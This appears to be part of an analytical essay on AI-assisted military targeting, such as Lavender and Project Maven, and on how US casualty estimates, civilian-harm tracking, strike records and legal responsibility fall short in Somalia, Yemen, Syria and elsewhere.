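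It is easier to assign responsibility for each decision than to work out how many deaths it caused. The leadership that raised the limit to 20 chose to accept more civilian deaths in each strike, whatever software its analysts were using. If the six accounts are right, whoever let officers adopt Lavender's names without examining the intelligence separately decided how many mistakes to accept. Commanders who knew the phone data were unreliable could have lowered the limit to allow for the error, or waited for someone to look at the building.

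## Checking the results after a strike

Israeli commanders could measure the error in their phone-based estimates only by finding out, after a sample of strikes, how many people had been in the buildings. The error in any casualty estimate or target score can likewise be measured only by comparing it with results. If nobody does this, an error can last for a whole war.

### Comparing predictions with results

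Larry Lewis co-wrote two studies, in 2010 and 2018, that recommended the US military check its casualty estimates against real strikes. According to the 2018 study, the estimation method "has never been calibrated with real world data", Defense Daily reported. Lewis said this was because the work lacked funding and a champion inside the Pentagon.

Suppose analysts predicted 3 casualties for each of 50 strikes, or 150 in all, and investigators later find that the strikes killed or injured between 200 and 300 civilians. The estimates accounted for only 50 to 75 per cent of the actual casualties, so a cut-off of 5 predicted casualties per strike is in effect a limit of 6.7 to 10 actual ones. Even with a range this wide, the defense secretary would know that the cut-off allowed more harm than its stated number.

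Choosing which strikes to compare is harder. Looking only at strikes that led to complaints would make the estimates seem worse than they are, while looking only at strikes with a written estimate would miss cases like the 2017 bombing in Mosul, where planners made no new estimate. A random sample of all strikes, including those rated low without an estimate, would avoid both problems. Investigators also have to count the injured, because American estimates include them.

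### From damage assessment to investigation

The damage assessment at the end of the targeting cycle is mainly about the target, not civilians. *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, Bagshaw's collection of military practice for the UN's humanitarian office, recommends an assessment whenever civilians may have been killed or injured. It also recommends *civilian casualty tracking*, keeping a continuous record of harm across an operation so that commanders can see patterns and change their methods.

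Aerial video can show a collapsed roof but not who is underneath it. Armed forces therefore depend on reports from residents, hospitals, journalists and monitoring groups. When American staff receive a report, they assess whether US forces struck at that place and time, and whether the strike more likely than not caused the reported harm.

A case from southern Somalia shows how a report can fail this test. US Africa Command confirmed that it carried out strikes near Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but did not accept that they had killed the 10 to 12 civilians reported dead. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting, adds that the command did not specify whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilian deaths in the area, but its figures were for 16 to 18 November and covered ground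 fighting as well as air strikes. The command may have been right that the evidence was too weak, but evidence often stays weak when nobody interviews the witnesses.

A more-likely-than-not standard is reasonable for deciding a single case, but adding up the results can give a misleading total. If ten reports each have a 40 per cent chance of being true, about four of them probably are, yet the official count will be zero. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the count will be ten, which is too high because only about six are probably true. In an air war over places that investigators rarely visit, an undercount is more likely.

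Some cases lead to a formal investigation. In 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman, Luul, and her young daughter, Mariam. The Pentagon's investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the strike team had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot who served in Somalia that year recalls "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". The pilot is anonymous and was describing the operation in general. But if both accounts are right, the procedures were too weak, and investigators who check only whether staff followed them will miss that.

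### Why the counts differ

McNeal gives the most favourable figures for the American method. Less than 1 per cent of pre-planned operations that followed it caused collateral damage. In 70 per cent of the cases that did, staff had failed to identify the target correctly, and in 22 per cent a weapon had malfunctioned. In the remaining 8 per cent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm because of the military advantage.

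McNeal based his account on public documents and field interviews, and his summary names no dataset that others could reanalyse. The figures are usually applied to Afghanistan. According to McNeal, the international force there needed approval from the president or the defense secretary for any pre-planned strike expected to cause even one civilian casualty. That rule probably helps to explain why harm was so rarely accepted deliberately. The 8 per cent figure would not carry over to a campaign with a limit of 10 or 20 expected civilian casualties per strike.

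The rate of under 1 per cent also leaves out urgent strikes in which staff skipped the method. It counts operations, so one that killed a single person counts the same as one that killed fifty. Most importantly, it includes only harm that the military learned about. If staff recorded only one harmful operation in ten, a recorded rate of 0.9 per cent would mean a true rate of 9 per cent. Mistaken identity is especially easy to miss because a civilian whom staff mistook for a fighter may stay in the records as a dead fighter.

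Reporters and researchers who visited the sites of US strikes found much more civilian harm than the military had reported. In 2021 the New York Times published a review of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the war against Islamic State. Its reporters also visited strike sites and concluded that the military had missed many deaths. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International linked five US strikes in Somalia to 14 civilian deaths. Hours before Amnesty released its study, Africa Command announced that it would review reports of civilian casualties from a recent strike.

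These findings show that the military's records miss deaths that a visitor can find, which is a good reason to doubt any low rate calculated from those records. They do not directly refute McNeal's rate, because the newspaper and Amnesty looked at strikes where someone had reported harm, and those cases cannot show what share of all strikes harm civilians.

Airwars works mostly from local sources and can count a death without the military's agreement. It rates an incident as "fair" if at least two credible sources report harm and the armed force probably or certainly acted nearby. Because sources disagree, it publishes a minimum and a maximum count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists between 91 and 167 civilian deaths in 37 incidents rated fair or confirmed, while the US military had admitted five. With weaker reports included, the alleged total is 244 to 407. These counts can be wrong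 because local sources may repeat each other, describe fighters as civilians, or blame the wrong air force.

There is no fixed multiplier for correcting official figures. In the battle for Deir Ezzor in eastern Syria, Airwars recorded at least 695 deaths, and the US conceded 3 per cent of that minimum. In Mosul it conceded more than a third. The coalition twice rejected one of the Deir Ezzor incidents as "non-credible", and staff reopened it only after widespread press coverage. The military's count therefore depends partly on which strikes journalists investigate.

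### Maven's first years in Somalia

If AI makes targeting more precise, civilian harm per strike should fall after its introduction. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, looked for such a fall in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared its records for the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results from the version in The Intercept. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those results.

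| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

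Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle, but other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. General Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Approval also moved to lower levels of command, and the military used more private contractors.

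The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so they applied to the end of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Comparing only those nine months with the following years would better separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, but it would leave few strikes to count. The ideal comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

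Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the military first trained the models on drone footage it had recorded there. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

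Palantir answered that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny found no response from the Pentagon in the article. The headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events, but the data cannot show that Maven caused the rise, and they do not support the claim that it reduced harm. Under the looser rules, the toll might have been higher without the software, but Palantir has offered no figures to show this.

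The same comparison would be harder to make for the present campaign in Somalia because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Oladipo (2026) reports in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the command called the pause temporary while it finalised a policy. By the start of December 2026, it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

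### The 2025 strikes in Yemen

In spring 2025, American forces bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The Pentagon later acknowledged that its operations that year had killed 153 civilians, all in three April strikes in Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that an attack on the port of Ras Issa killed 80 civilians and injured more than 170, and that one on a migrant detention centre in Saada killed 68 and injured 47. Another 18 incidents, three of them in Somalia, were still under investigation.

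Airwars counted 258 deaths, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). If the two figures cover the same operations, the 153 deaths the Pentagon admitted are about 59 per cent of the Airwars total, a far larger share than at Deir Ezzor. The open cases could narrow the gap. The Pentagon reached its figure without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses, so it may have missed smaller incidents that left less evidence.

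It is not publicly known whether AI recommended any of the three targets, and other explanations are at least as plausible. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had allowed lower levels of command to authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of target. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a study, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that used Airwars data on 884 air operations from 2007 to May 2025. The study linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. The ratio of civilians to combatants killed was highest in the first months of Trump's second term, at 2.3 to 1.

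The Pentagon told Congress that it had a strong record of complying with the law of war. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to examine the port and detention-centre attacks as possible war crimes. The planners' casualty estimates would help settle the argument. If planners expected about 250 casualties at the port, somebody decided the target was worth that many. If they expected ten, the estimate was badly wrong. At the detention centre, planners may not have known they were attacking a place full of migrants. The Pentagon has published the results but not the estimates, so nobody outside it can tell which of these failures occurred.

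### The Pentagon's plan and what happened to it

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to improve how the military tracks, investigates and reduces civilian harm. The plan called for up-to-date mapping of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress made a legal requirement, was to train forces and develop tools.

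The administration began to dismantle the programme in 2025, although senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Hegseth to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Such an assistant could help staff sort through reports, but it cannot replace missing records.

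The Pentagon's internal watchdog published its review in May 2026, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) plan. Its main findings, as reported in the press, were these:

- *Unfinished objectives.* The Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's main objectives by the end of 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* ("Internal Pentagon report").
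- *Cuts before a decision.* Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. In May 2025 the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre.
- *Legal risk.* The department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

These last two findings come from Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). At a hearing that week, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll replied that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and that reorganisation explained some of the disruption, but the committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, did not believe him.

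Others thought the inspector general had been too lenient. The centre's former head of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security noted doubts about the office's political independence after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. But it also said that many of the report's findings matched earlier research on the plan under President Biden, so the cuts don't explain every failure.

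The effect on feedback about strikes was immediate. Around the time the report appeared, the commander of the war in Iran said that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The inspector general had noted that the military stopped funding a database that could have helped corroborate such reports. Al Jazeera also cites a report that Southern Command, which covers Latin America, could no longer receive reports of civilian casualties. In August, Rose and Allam wrote that the backlash might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

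Britain has a weaker record of counting civilian deaths. For years its official count of civilians killed in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was one. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) links the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm to its plans for more autonomous targeting. The connection is sound because the ministry requires people to understand the AI systems they use, but it cannot tell them how often a system leads to civilian deaths if it does not count those deaths.

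### What a strike record should contain

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in an American air strike in Iraq in February 2024. The US military later accepted that its strikes had probably killed two civilians. A senior US official, named only as Moore in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, said that the military had been using computer vision to find threats and that Maven had become "exceptionally critical". When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes (Airwars, 2026).

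If that is true, the US military cannot calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, even in secret. To do so, it would need one file for each strike that holds:

- the name and version of every model that contributed, and its settings, including the cut-off score;
- the images, intercepts and database entries that the software used, with the date of each;
- the score or recommendation, and any warning on the screen;
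- the casualty estimate, its range and the information behind it;
- the names of the analyst and the approving officer, what they opened, and how long they spent on it;
- the reasons for approving the strike, including why the military advantage justified the expected harm;
- the result, with later reports of civilian harm added to the same file.

The record of each strike should include the model version, because an update may introduce errors. If harmful strikes rise from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100 after an update, staff can suspend that version, though with numbers this small the rise could be due to chance and would need checking. The record must also include a copy of the inputs as they were on the day, rather than a link to a live database, where someone may have corrected the entry since the attack. The military should also keep a sample of rejected recommendations so it can tell whether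 reviewers are turning down the wrong targets.

Without such a file, the facts can take years to emerge, as a case from Syria shows. In October 2019 US forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat, who says he was on his way home from work, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Investigators would want to know what else the commander knew, and whether the software labelled the vehicle as a threat or only as a vehicle. A threat label would be a software error, but if the software only identified a vehicle, any mistake was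 made by the people who interpreted the detection.

Software can save most of the entries in such files automatically, which addresses the objection that officers in a fast campaign have no time for paperwork. If armed forces object that the files would be valuable to an enemy, access can be limited to inspectors with security clearance. A more serious worry is that officers who fear punishment will write defensively. To reduce this risk, a force could use routine error studies only for learning and open a separate disciplinary case when there are signs of recklessness.

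### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, because the duty to verify a target remains with the people who plan and decide on an attack. But a commander who reasonably relied on bad information has not necessarily committed a crime. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends partly on feedback. If an officer knows from internal checks that one recommendation in ten is wrong and still approves targets without examining them, the officer has a poor excuse. If nobody measured the error rate, the officer can plausibly claim not to have known it. Senior commanders who chose not to measure the error rate should not benefit from that ignorance.

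*The state* is easier to hold legally responsible. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove which officer was at fault or whether software was involved. Enforcement is difficult because victims abroad rarely succeed in the attacker's courts. A state can also admit a death without admitting a violation, as the Pentagon did for the three strikes in Yemen.

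*The developer* usually has the strongest protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court largely protected military contractors from claims over design defects, provided that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Under this rule, a company that told the military its targeting model failed in cloud would be much better protected than one that hid the test results. The protection makes sense where the armed force chose the settings, but it gives developers little legal reason to look for dangers they don't yet know about.

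If the strike on the house full of displaced families led to an inquiry, a complete file would help investigators establish who was responsible. If the officer had dismissed a warning about old population data, the officer would bear the most responsibility. If headquarters had switched the warning off to speed up approvals, responsibility would lie mainly with whoever ordered that. If the supplier's last update had disabled the warning and the supplier had known but told nobody, the supplier should also be held responsible. In every case, the state would owe the families an explanation, and compensation if the strike broke the law. All three cases could involve the same bomb and the same 20-second approval, so without the file investigators would have only the officer's signature to go on.
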